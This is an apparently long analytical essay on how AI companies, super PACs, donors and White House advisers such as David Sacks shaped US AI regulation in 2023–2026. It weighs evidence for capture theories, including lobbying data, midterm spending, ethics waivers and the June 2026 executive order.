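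By 2025 the positions had moved closer together, largely because the bills had become milder. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta already published something like the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat a company as compliant if it had joined federal testing or signed the European Union's code of practice. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs objected that a state was taking the lead, but also praised the bill's provisions for startups. That praise counts against the barrier theory, because the firm invests in startups and had good reason to complain on their behalf.

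The companies have been most consistent on preempting state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. That June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. It would have freed incumbents and newcomers alike from state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so the barrier theory can't explain why incumbents wanted it.

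Companies may object to state laws because obeying fifty different ones is expensive, but a strict federal law would solve that problem as well as a weak one. It therefore matters what a company offers in exchange for relief from state laws, and OpenAI offered voluntary testing.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so there is no final text from 2026 on which to compare the companies' positions. In his essays that year, Amodei called for binding tests and for a government power to block dangerous releases. On paper, Anthropic is therefore the only large developer whose requests have become stricter since 2023, which makes it the best remaining candidate for the barrier theory.

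### Public support and private lobbying

A company's public position can differ from what its lobbyists ask for. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation, *TIME* published documents in which OpenAI had urged European officials not to put general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 in the high-risk category of the AI Act. Wei, Ezell and colleagues wrote in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that many companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

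Lobbying disclosures can't settle which position a company really holds, because the law requires it to name the bills and topics it lobbied on but not the side it took. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that figure covers all its lobbying, including on child safety and trade.

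The disclosures do show who is lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. A congressional staffer told them that companies lobby far more than everyone else. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules on general-purpose AI, and bigger companies may have more control over their decisions. This affects how to read the table above, because a company can stay silent on a bill while its trade association lobbies against it.

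### What 17 interviews found

Most persuasion leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues asked people who had observed it. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

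| Channel | Interviews naming it | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives hold meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing power shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release flattering ones |
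| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor content and events and cultivate journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies or investors fund politicians |

As an example of agenda-setting, Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly tell officials the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. Interviewees also cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, as a case of a company setting the default for later law. One former congressional staffer thought a large company might want to turn its existing practice into law so that its competitors would have to operate "at that level". This describes SB 53 rather well, though holding competitors to the same practice would also be a good reason to pass the bill if the practice were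 sound.

Most of the interviewees who discussed the content of policy feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three mentioned AI policy being used to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs". The other said that AI developers had no use for such barriers yet because they hadn't found a way to make money. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic made a profit for two quarters in 2026 and now has a market to protect. Most interviewees thought that industry had not captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

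The study is good evidence of what well-placed outsiders believed in early 2024, and it supports the weak-rules theory over the barrier theory. Agenda-setting got 15 mentions and advocacy got 13, but these counts don't measure how much effect either channel has. The researchers chose the experts through lists, searches and referrals rather than at random, and showing them a list of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The experts also named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, and without agreement on the public interest, nobody can show that a policy has moved away from it.

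Some of the numbers are also out of date. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, 18 months before the AI industry launched its first large political committee.

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 documented instances of capture mechanisms. The most common kinds were shaping public debate and "elusion of law", their term for violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common arguments they found were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape and is against the national interest. They also found former policymakers moving to jobs at large AI companies, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

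All three arguments favor fewer rules, so the study fits the weak-rules theory. But it covers a wide range of issues, and a copyright dispute is little evidence of whether companies have weakened tests for dangerous abilities. A count of attempts also doesn't show how many changed a rule, which is the evidence Carpenter and Moss would want.

### Election money

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has received large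 sums from Anthropic.

Leading the Future's (2026) year-end report to the Federal Election Commission covers the network's lead committee. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which the writer Molly White maintains, update the figures using later filings.

| Date | Committees counted | Raised | Spent | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
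| 31 December 2025 | Lead committee | $50.3 million | $11.0 million | Leading the Future |
| 31 March 2026 | Lead committee | $75.5 million | $24.4 million | Transformer |
| After the November election | Whole network | $80.8 million | $37.6 million for or against candidates | Citation Needed |

The rows measure slightly different things. The lead committee had spent $24.4 million by March, including $20 million sent to its own Democratic arm, Think Big, and Republican arm, American Mission. It sent them another $20 million in the second quarter and still had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

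The network said that it and its affiliated committees and nonprofits had raised much more, $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). The lead committee's filing accounts for about 40% of that. Outsiders can't check the whole sum because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Four people gave 93% of the $80.8 million in disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million between them. The Brockmans' gift was personal and did not come from OpenAI, but a legislator would probably see little difference.

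Public First's three super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million by 9 July 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The gap suggests that the amount raised leaves out transfers from Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the PACs. Federal filings list the nonprofit as the biggest donor to the network's Republican arm. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in April the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash and had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million.

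Anthropic has stipulated that its money can't be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's advertising about AI policy, that frees other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

Meta has acted on its own and concentrated on the states. An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two Meta committees, with $45 million and $20 million, that were still dormant in June 2026. It lists only $1.9 million in spending by Meta, in Texas and Illinois.

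### Results of the midterms

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future, which was funded by industry donors, spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent between $13 million and $15 million for him, depending on the count. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had similar views on AI safety and had also campaigned on it. New York kept the law, though the industry's donors may have frightened other legislators, which was probably part of their aim.

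Both networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated that by 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the contested general election Leading the Future spent the most on was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished with a little over $20 million in the bank. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

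Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Their many victories in safe seats are weak evidence that their spending worked. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how backing favourites raises a success rate, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, then advertised a success rate of about 92%.

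The results do not clearly show what voters think of AI safety rules. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it has an interest in saying so, and most of the Republicans it backed in close races lost too. Voters were also angry about data centres and jobs, which have little to do with tests for dangerous abilities. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", so voters persuaded by either were not choosing a policy on frontier models.

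Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre campaigns for limits on political money and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. It may be right about access to politicians, but its total includes donors with opposing aims. In the Bores race, the two sides spent more than $21 million fighting each other, and the side that wanted stricter rules spent more.

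Leading the Future gives the weak-rules theory strong evidence of intent and action, two of the things that Carpenter and Moss require. Its donors wanted to override state safety laws and spent heavily on trying. There is no evidence that they succeeded in Congress, since the Senate had already rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 and the expensive campaigns of 2026 mostly failed. The corresponding evidence for the barrier theory is that Anthropic, a leading developer, paid for a campaign for stricter rules, which critics think would help its business, as Citation Needed notes. But the laws that Public First defends place their main duties on companies of Anthropic's size, so the critics still have to name a newcomer that those laws would keep out.

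### Executives who wanted formal rules

By the summer of 2026, some of the companies that had wanted fewer rules were unhappy with the result. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a late-June Politico report in which executives at frontier developers said the administration's case-by-case interventions were more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives had just seen the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and a government-managed launch of OpenAI's newest one, and they now wanted a formal framework.

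This fits neither theory well. An industry that had captured its regulator would not expect an overnight export ban. Nor do the executives' complaints suggest a plot against startups, since predictable rules help anyone who has to plan a release. The likelier motive is a desire for stable rules. Two years earlier, an expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies wanted rules that "don't just fluctuate every second". But companies can want formal rules and still want them to be weak, and because the executives spoke anonymously, nobody can hold them to supporting a particular bill.

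### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September company leaders signed a formal agreement at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), and investors and startup founders in San Francisco were delighted. The article, by an Associated Press reporter, judged that the country was further from governing AI than a few years before. That is a fair description of federal policy, because Biden's order had required developers to report their safety tests, while cooperation under the accord is voluntary. It is too strong if it includes the states, since California had no frontier safety law in 2023 and has one now.

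The accord relies on the companies' own safety staff, outside auditors and reports to company boards. On 3 December 2026 the White House added deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that should guide the audits. This lets each company define the scope of its audit first, though it may do no harm if the contracts leave the scope open.

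Monitoring falls mainly to auditors whom the companies pay and to directors who answer to shareholders. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had worried that AI auditors might lack independence, because of who employs them and because they attend the same events as the people they assess.

Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, has a point that securities law gives the audits some force, since a company that lies to investors about its safety controls can face lawsuits and penalties. But securities law protects investors from deception and does not set a level of safety, so a company that admitted to poor controls might release a dangerous model without deceiving anyone. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader case against leaving safety to the companies in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*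 (2026).

The accord is the best evidence so far for the weak-rules theory, because it gives companies the kind of oversight that OpenAI had offered in 2025 in exchange for relief from state laws. It isn't proof, because the president had independently opposed binding rules, and nothing public shows that the companies talked him out of a stricter plan. The accord also hasn't replaced any state laws yet. SB 53 remains in force, the RAISE Act has yet to take effect, and the accord's audits add a check that neither law requires. If Congress or the courts removed the state laws, leaving only the accord, companies would have exchanged legal duties for promises, and Carpenter and Moss's test would be much easier to meet.

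## How advisers shape White House AI policy

President Trump signed the AI orders and announced the accord, but advisers drafted them and decided much of what he heard beforehand. Their influence is hard to document. Companies must report their lobbying and super PACs must report their spending, but nobody has to report a phone call to the president. Most of what the public knows about these advisers therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously and often had a side in the dispute.

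Access to the president probably matters most, because someone who can phone him on the morning of a signing can undo weeks of work by officials without that access. Drafting matters too, because whoever writes the first version of an order decides whether a review is voluntary, how long it lasts and which department runs it. Colleagues then have to argue against an existing text. Advisers also choose whom to consult. When Trump announced the task force under Jay Clayton, he said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The people who run it will decide how much attention each group gets.

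Influence over appointments lasts longer than influence over a single decision, because an adviser who can block a candidate or have an official removed affects every decision that person would have made. The administration removed a director of the government's testing centre, for example.

An adviser who speaks for the administration can also change what companies do before any rule exists. At an Amazon conference in June 2025, David Sacks gave his first public remarks on AI as an official. The law firm Mintz wrote them up for its clients in *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President’s Plan* (2025), which called him the lead architect of the administration's coming AI Action Plan and described his approach as deregulatory.

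### David Sacks's part-time job

Trump named Sacks his "A.I. & Crypto Czar" on 5 December 2024. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he had co-founded. Four days after the appointment, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) pointed out that he would not need Senate confirmation. Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, later cited press reports that the White House had created the role for him and then scaled it back because he did not want to give up Craft or go through confirmation. Sacks wrote that he would spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

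His status as a special government employee made this possible. Such employees may keep a private job and its pay, but they may work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Any day on which they do more than trivial government work counts towards the limit, wherever they do it.

In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress sent Sacks a letter asking how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached his 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every weekday since the inauguration (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). But that assumes a full-time job, and somebody who works half of the roughly 260 weekdays in a year uses about 130 days. Craft said that he was splitting his weeks to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as czar. Both claims are plausible, but outsiders couldn't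 check them without a list of the days.

David Sacks left the post in March 2026, 14 months after he started. He told Bloomberg that he had "used up that time", according to an extract from The Verge on the Institute for Family Studies website (2026). An administration official confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that his term had ended and that the 130 days had not been consecutive.

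### The waivers

Federal law makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part in a matter that will directly and predictably affect the employee's own finances. The official who appointed the employee can waive the ban in writing after finding the financial interest too small to affect the employee's work. Sacks received two such waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

In the first, dated 5 March 2025 and quoted by The Lever, the White House counsel David Warrington waived any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital-asset industry. The phrase refers to policies that affect a whole industry, rather than a contract or lawsuit involving one company. An adviser on AI or crypto policy works mainly on such matters, so the waiver covered most of the job.

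*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings before it took effect, at least $85 million of it his own. The private stakes he kept made up less than 3.8% of his investments, and Warrington reasoned that such a small share was unlikely to affect his integrity. Using a percentage is a sensible way to measure temptation, but it lets rich people keep large stakes, since 3.8% of $1 billion is $38 million. Warren noted that Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential, so the public couldn't verify the percentage.

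The White House posted the AI waiver in June 2025. According to Axios (2025), it showed Sacks selling his holdings in companies that train large models or own data centres, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Loizos (2025) reported in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* that he had also begun to sell his interests in about 90 venture capital funds. A source close to Sacks told her that Craft now had to run every AI or crypto deal past White House ethics officials.

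Public documents show that Sacks and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. *The New York Times*, which investigated the holdings that November, found that his filings classed hundreds of these companies as software or hardware makers even though they advertised themselves as AI businesses. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers", which she compared to a pardon issued in advance.

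Sacks replied on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. This is believable because xAI's valuation rose sharply after he sold, and special government employees don't qualify for the tax deferral that full-time officials get when they sell assets to avoid a conflict.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. According to Warrington's memo, the White House had consulted the office, as the law requires, but the decision was the White House's to make. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

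Because of the waivers, Sacks apparently didn't break the law by working on AI policy, but his investments may still have affected his advice. Craft has invested in Replit, which sells an AI coding tool, and in the defence contractor Anduril, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. Replit builds its product largely on other companies' models. Firms of this kind gain little from looser testing of frontier models, which they don't train. They could gain more if preemption ended state laws like Colorado's, which cover companies that use AI in sensitive decisions. His portfolio alone therefore gives more reason to worry about his advice on preemption than about his advice on frontier safety.

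### The push for preemption

NPR reported that the White House had shelved the idea of an executive order on state AI laws the first few times Sacks proposed it. The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on those laws. When Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025, he assigned Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to draft a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

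Kratsios has kept a lower profile but holds a stronger formal position, a full-time post that required Senate confirmation. He has signed or overseen much of the administration's science policy. Between his two periods in government, he was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Meta later bought a 49% stake in the company.

The White House published its proposal on 20 March 2026. It urged Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" and argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is inherently interstate, according to the consultancy FGS Global (2026). Congress has not passed the proposal.

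It is hard to say how much of this was due to Sacks. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure for months, and Trump had called for a single national standard in the summer of 2025. Opponents had access too. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. Shortly afterward, he told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was his judgment, not his conflicts of interest. The distinction is useful because somebody with no investments could have given the same advice.

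### What changed when he left

Sacks was already co-chair of PCAST, the president's science and technology council, when news reports described him as moving there. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which announced the council in January 2025, named the president's science adviser and the AI and crypto czar as co-chairs. In March 2026 Sacks gave up the czar post and stayed on as co-chair.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) may have up to 24 members, and it can only advise. Almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, and university scientists were nearly absent (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The first 13 included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman (Goldman,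 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), and he chose nobody from Anthropic. A council like this gives some companies a regular, public way to advise the president, while their rivals have to ask for a meeting.

When Sacks lost the title of special adviser, he also lost his place on the White House staff and the duties that the December order had given to that office. But six months later, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described him as a powerful outside adviser who could still reach the president directly. That September, when he dismissed fears about AI as a panic, CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI".

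His departure may even have loosened the legal limits on him. The conflict-of-interest law applies to government employees. Members of advisory councils usually count as special government employees while they do the council's work, but a personal call to the president about an unsigned order probably isn't council work. A private citizen needs no waiver to make that call and doesn't have to track days worked for the government.

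Basu also traced the influence of *All-In* beyond Sacks. David Friedberg, another of its four hosts, sits on PCAST. In September 2026 Huang paused a live interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". The White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump had always listened to a variety of experts, and that his open line to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead. But the network's influence has limits. Basu reported talk of a third host, Chamath Palihapitiya, for a new job in charge of AI, but within two weeks Trump had put Clayton in charge of the task force instead.

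### From 90 days to 30

The executive order of 2 June 2026 is the best-documented case of advisers changing the text of an AI policy. It grew out of officials' alarm that spring at the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

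Meanwhile, officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating a milder draft, under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. The White House scheduled a ceremony for 21 May and invited technology executives.

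Sacks, who had left his White House job two months earlier, attended official briefings on the draft that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On the day of the planned signing, he phoned Trump to object. Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls, and someone also tried to get Vice President JD Vance's staff to raise concerns. Trump called off the ceremony while some guests were still on their way.

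Twelve days later he signed a different version, under which developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days of early access. AIP's science-policy newsletter *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reported that the order states it creates no mandatory "governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A classified test designed by the Defense Department will determine which models count as frontier models. Sacks called the 30-day period a "game changer", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*. In a post that NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quoted approvingly, he stressed that the order rules out an "FDA for AI".

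Parts of this story are on the public record, while others depend on people who would not give their names.

| Claim | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Hassett floated a licensing system and Wiles rejected it | Their public statements |
| Sacks told officials that he wouldn't oppose the draft | Unnamed sources, relayed by Kahn |
| Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg phoned Trump | Press accounts, relayed by Kahn |
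| Trump cancelled because he "didn't like certain aspects" and feared losing the lead over China | His own remarks to reporters |
| The review period fell from 90 days to 30 | Press accounts of the draft, and the text of the signed order |
| Sacks approved of the final version | His own posts |

According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks warned Trump that a voluntary review might work as a licence in practice, because few companies would dare to refuse it, and that a later administration might make it compulsory. Both are serious arguments. The new wording only partly addresses the first, since companies can feel pressure to take part even when participation is officially voluntary. It does not address the second, because a later president can replace the whole order. The shorter review limits the damage if either happens.

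The timing is strong evidence that the calls mattered. Officials had finished the draft, the objectors phoned, Trump cancelled within hours, and the next version was closer to what they wanted. Trump's explanation also matched their argument about China. It is less clear whose call was decisive, or whether Trump already had doubts. The industry was also divided, so AI companies did not defeat the safety rule as a group. Musk and Zuckerberg had a more direct stake than Sacks because their companies would have faced the longer review, while Sacks had sold his shares in both.

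Whether the public lost anything depends on how long a good test takes. Testers who need six weeks to examine a model's hacking abilities can no longer finish before release, but those who need two weeks still can. Trump wasn't giving in to his voters. In a poll of Republicans that Kahn reported, 79% wanted the government to test models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the poll, so its wording may be slanted. But more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models.

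### Rival offices

Disagreement over who should run the tests had complicated the May draft. The Commerce Department wanted its own centre to keep the lead, but the intelligence agencies also wanted the job, according to a *Washington Post* story that Kahn cites. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. His department tests no AI models, but he had a reason to be involved because banks would be obvious targets for a model that is good at hacking.

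Bessent's role annoyed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office coordinates the government's defence against cyberattacks. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross hadn't acted urgently enough. This account comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Cairncross's office didn't respond to Axios, and the White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the two men were working closely together.

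Huston's statement carries little weight because a White House would issue it whether or not the dispute was real. The anonymous accounts are also weak evidence of who was right, since people who describe a colleague as slow, or as "the more reasonable actor", are usually trying to help someone. But the dispute itself is easy to believe, because Axios found complaints from both sides and no statute gives either office clear authority over frontier models.

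The rivalry became more important as specialists left the White House, because policy then depended more on which cabinet member Trump trusted at the time. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz and the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had worked with Sacks on the national framework. On 6 June he announced that he would leave at the end of the month and gave no reason, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026), a Reuters report. Cairncross's head of policy was also leaving. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on preemption, was reportedly continuing their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been out of favour but regained influence when he signed the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

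The task force gave Clayton formal responsibility for the problem. He went through a Senate confirmation hearing in July 2026 for his post as director of national intelligence, and senators can summon him to explain himself, which they could hardly do with an outside adviser. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head the task force with him, and Kupor is also a co-chair. Informal influence continued under the new arrangement. In November, staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, according to unnamed sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

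### Advisers whom donors paid for

Sacks's allies make a similar complaint about the other side. They say that a few rich people who fear AI have funded the experts who advise the government, and that those experts have written the donors' fears into policy.

Brendan Bordelon's 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people in technology policy and pays them to work in government for a year or two. More than a dozen of its AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Bordelon that the fellows directed attention towards speculative catastrophes and away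 from present harms such as biased algorithms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared they would help bring in a licensing system that protected the leading companies.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Horizon argues that Congress lacks technical staff and that the fellows work for the offices that take them on. Both points are reasonable, but a donor can have an effect without giving instructions. If a foundation pays for people who worry about one kind of risk but nobody funds those worried about another, legislators will hear more about the first.

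In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in important Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress did not pass a licensing law, so Raji's fear has not come true, and neither group of fellows has brought about a major AI safety statute.

In *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023), Bordelon reported that staff at RAND, a large research organisation that works mostly for the federal government, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological risks. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and Jeff Alstott, one of its senior scientists,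 had both worked in Biden's White House before they joined RAND.

A RAND spokesman confirmed that its staff had taken part, and defended this as what a think tank is for. The evidence of participation is stronger than the evidence of Sacks's phone call, because a named person admitted it. The evidence that the donor's money mattered is weak. RAND takes in roughly $400 million a year, so the grants came to about 4% of its income. That is close to the share of Sacks's investments in his first waiver, and the same caution applies, because a small part of the total can still be most of the funding for one programme.

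Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy supported Matheny because he already held these views, just as Trump appointed Sacks knowing that he disliked regulation. Matheny had studied catastrophic risks at Oxford and directed an intelligence research agency years before RAND received these grants. Open Philanthropy had also paid to set up the Georgetown research centre he founded in 2019.

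### Anthropic's investors

In 2026 critics added a commercial motive to the charge. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both invested early in Anthropic, so their shares gain value if the campaign groups they fund win rules that help the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired former Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's testing centre.

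The hosts of *All-In* went further in September. After a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, published warnings that alarmed Washington, they spent much of an episode presenting the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, Basu reported. That claim requires evidence that somebody coordinated the reaction. Some of the people involved shared donors, but this doesn't establish coordination, and many people who want stricter rules, including Bannon, come from political circles with little connection to Anthropic's investors.

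Moskovitz has moved part of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which reduces his personal gain, though his charitable causes still benefit if the company does well. After OpenAI's boardroom crisis in 2023, Tallinn argued that the world should not rely on voluntary governance of this kind. Because he is an investor in Anthropic, this amounts to asking for binding rules on his own company. His position is consistent with sincere concern, but also with wanting rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals, so the argument still depends on what the rules contain.

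### How to tell influence from selection

For either accusation to be true, the money must have changed what the adviser recommended, and the recommendation must have changed the rule. Reporters have found decent evidence that recommendations changed the June order, after the phone calls, and the Biden order, after RAND's drafting. They have found very little evidence that money changed the recommendations.

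Drafts would help most with the second part. If the White House released the May and June 2026 texts with the comments on each, readers could see who had asked for 30 days. For 2023, it could release the reporting requirement as it stood before and after RAND worked on it. The requirement could also have had sources other than RAND, since AI companies had promised the White House that July that they would test their models, and Altman had asked Congress for far more.

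Judging whether a financial interest shaped an adviser's position requires comparing the position before and after the interest changed. Critics have a strong case if the adviser changed position soon after acquiring a stake or a grant, and a weaker one if the adviser kept the same position after selling the stake. Sacks continued to oppose strict frontier rules after selling his shares in xAI and Meta, which suggests that those shares weren't the reason, although he still had hundreds of other technology investments.

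Choosing people for their existing views is a form of influence too. Voters can hold a president responsible for his advisers, but they can't vote out a foundation that pays for a Senate fellow. Sacks may also have been chosen partly because of money, since he hosted a fundraiser for Trump in June 2024 that reportedly raised about $12 million. Even if his appointment was a reward, that wouldn't show that his later advice was insincere.

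An adviser's motives are easiest to judge when his beliefs and financial interests conflict. For Sacks, a collapse in AI share prices would create such a conflict. In late 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", which fits his free-market principles. Weeks later he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Bannon and Clark both suspect that investors would ask for a rescue, and NPR recalled that Sacks was among those who called most loudly for government help after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. If he opposed a rescue that would have saved Craft's investments, his critics would have to reconsider their view of him.

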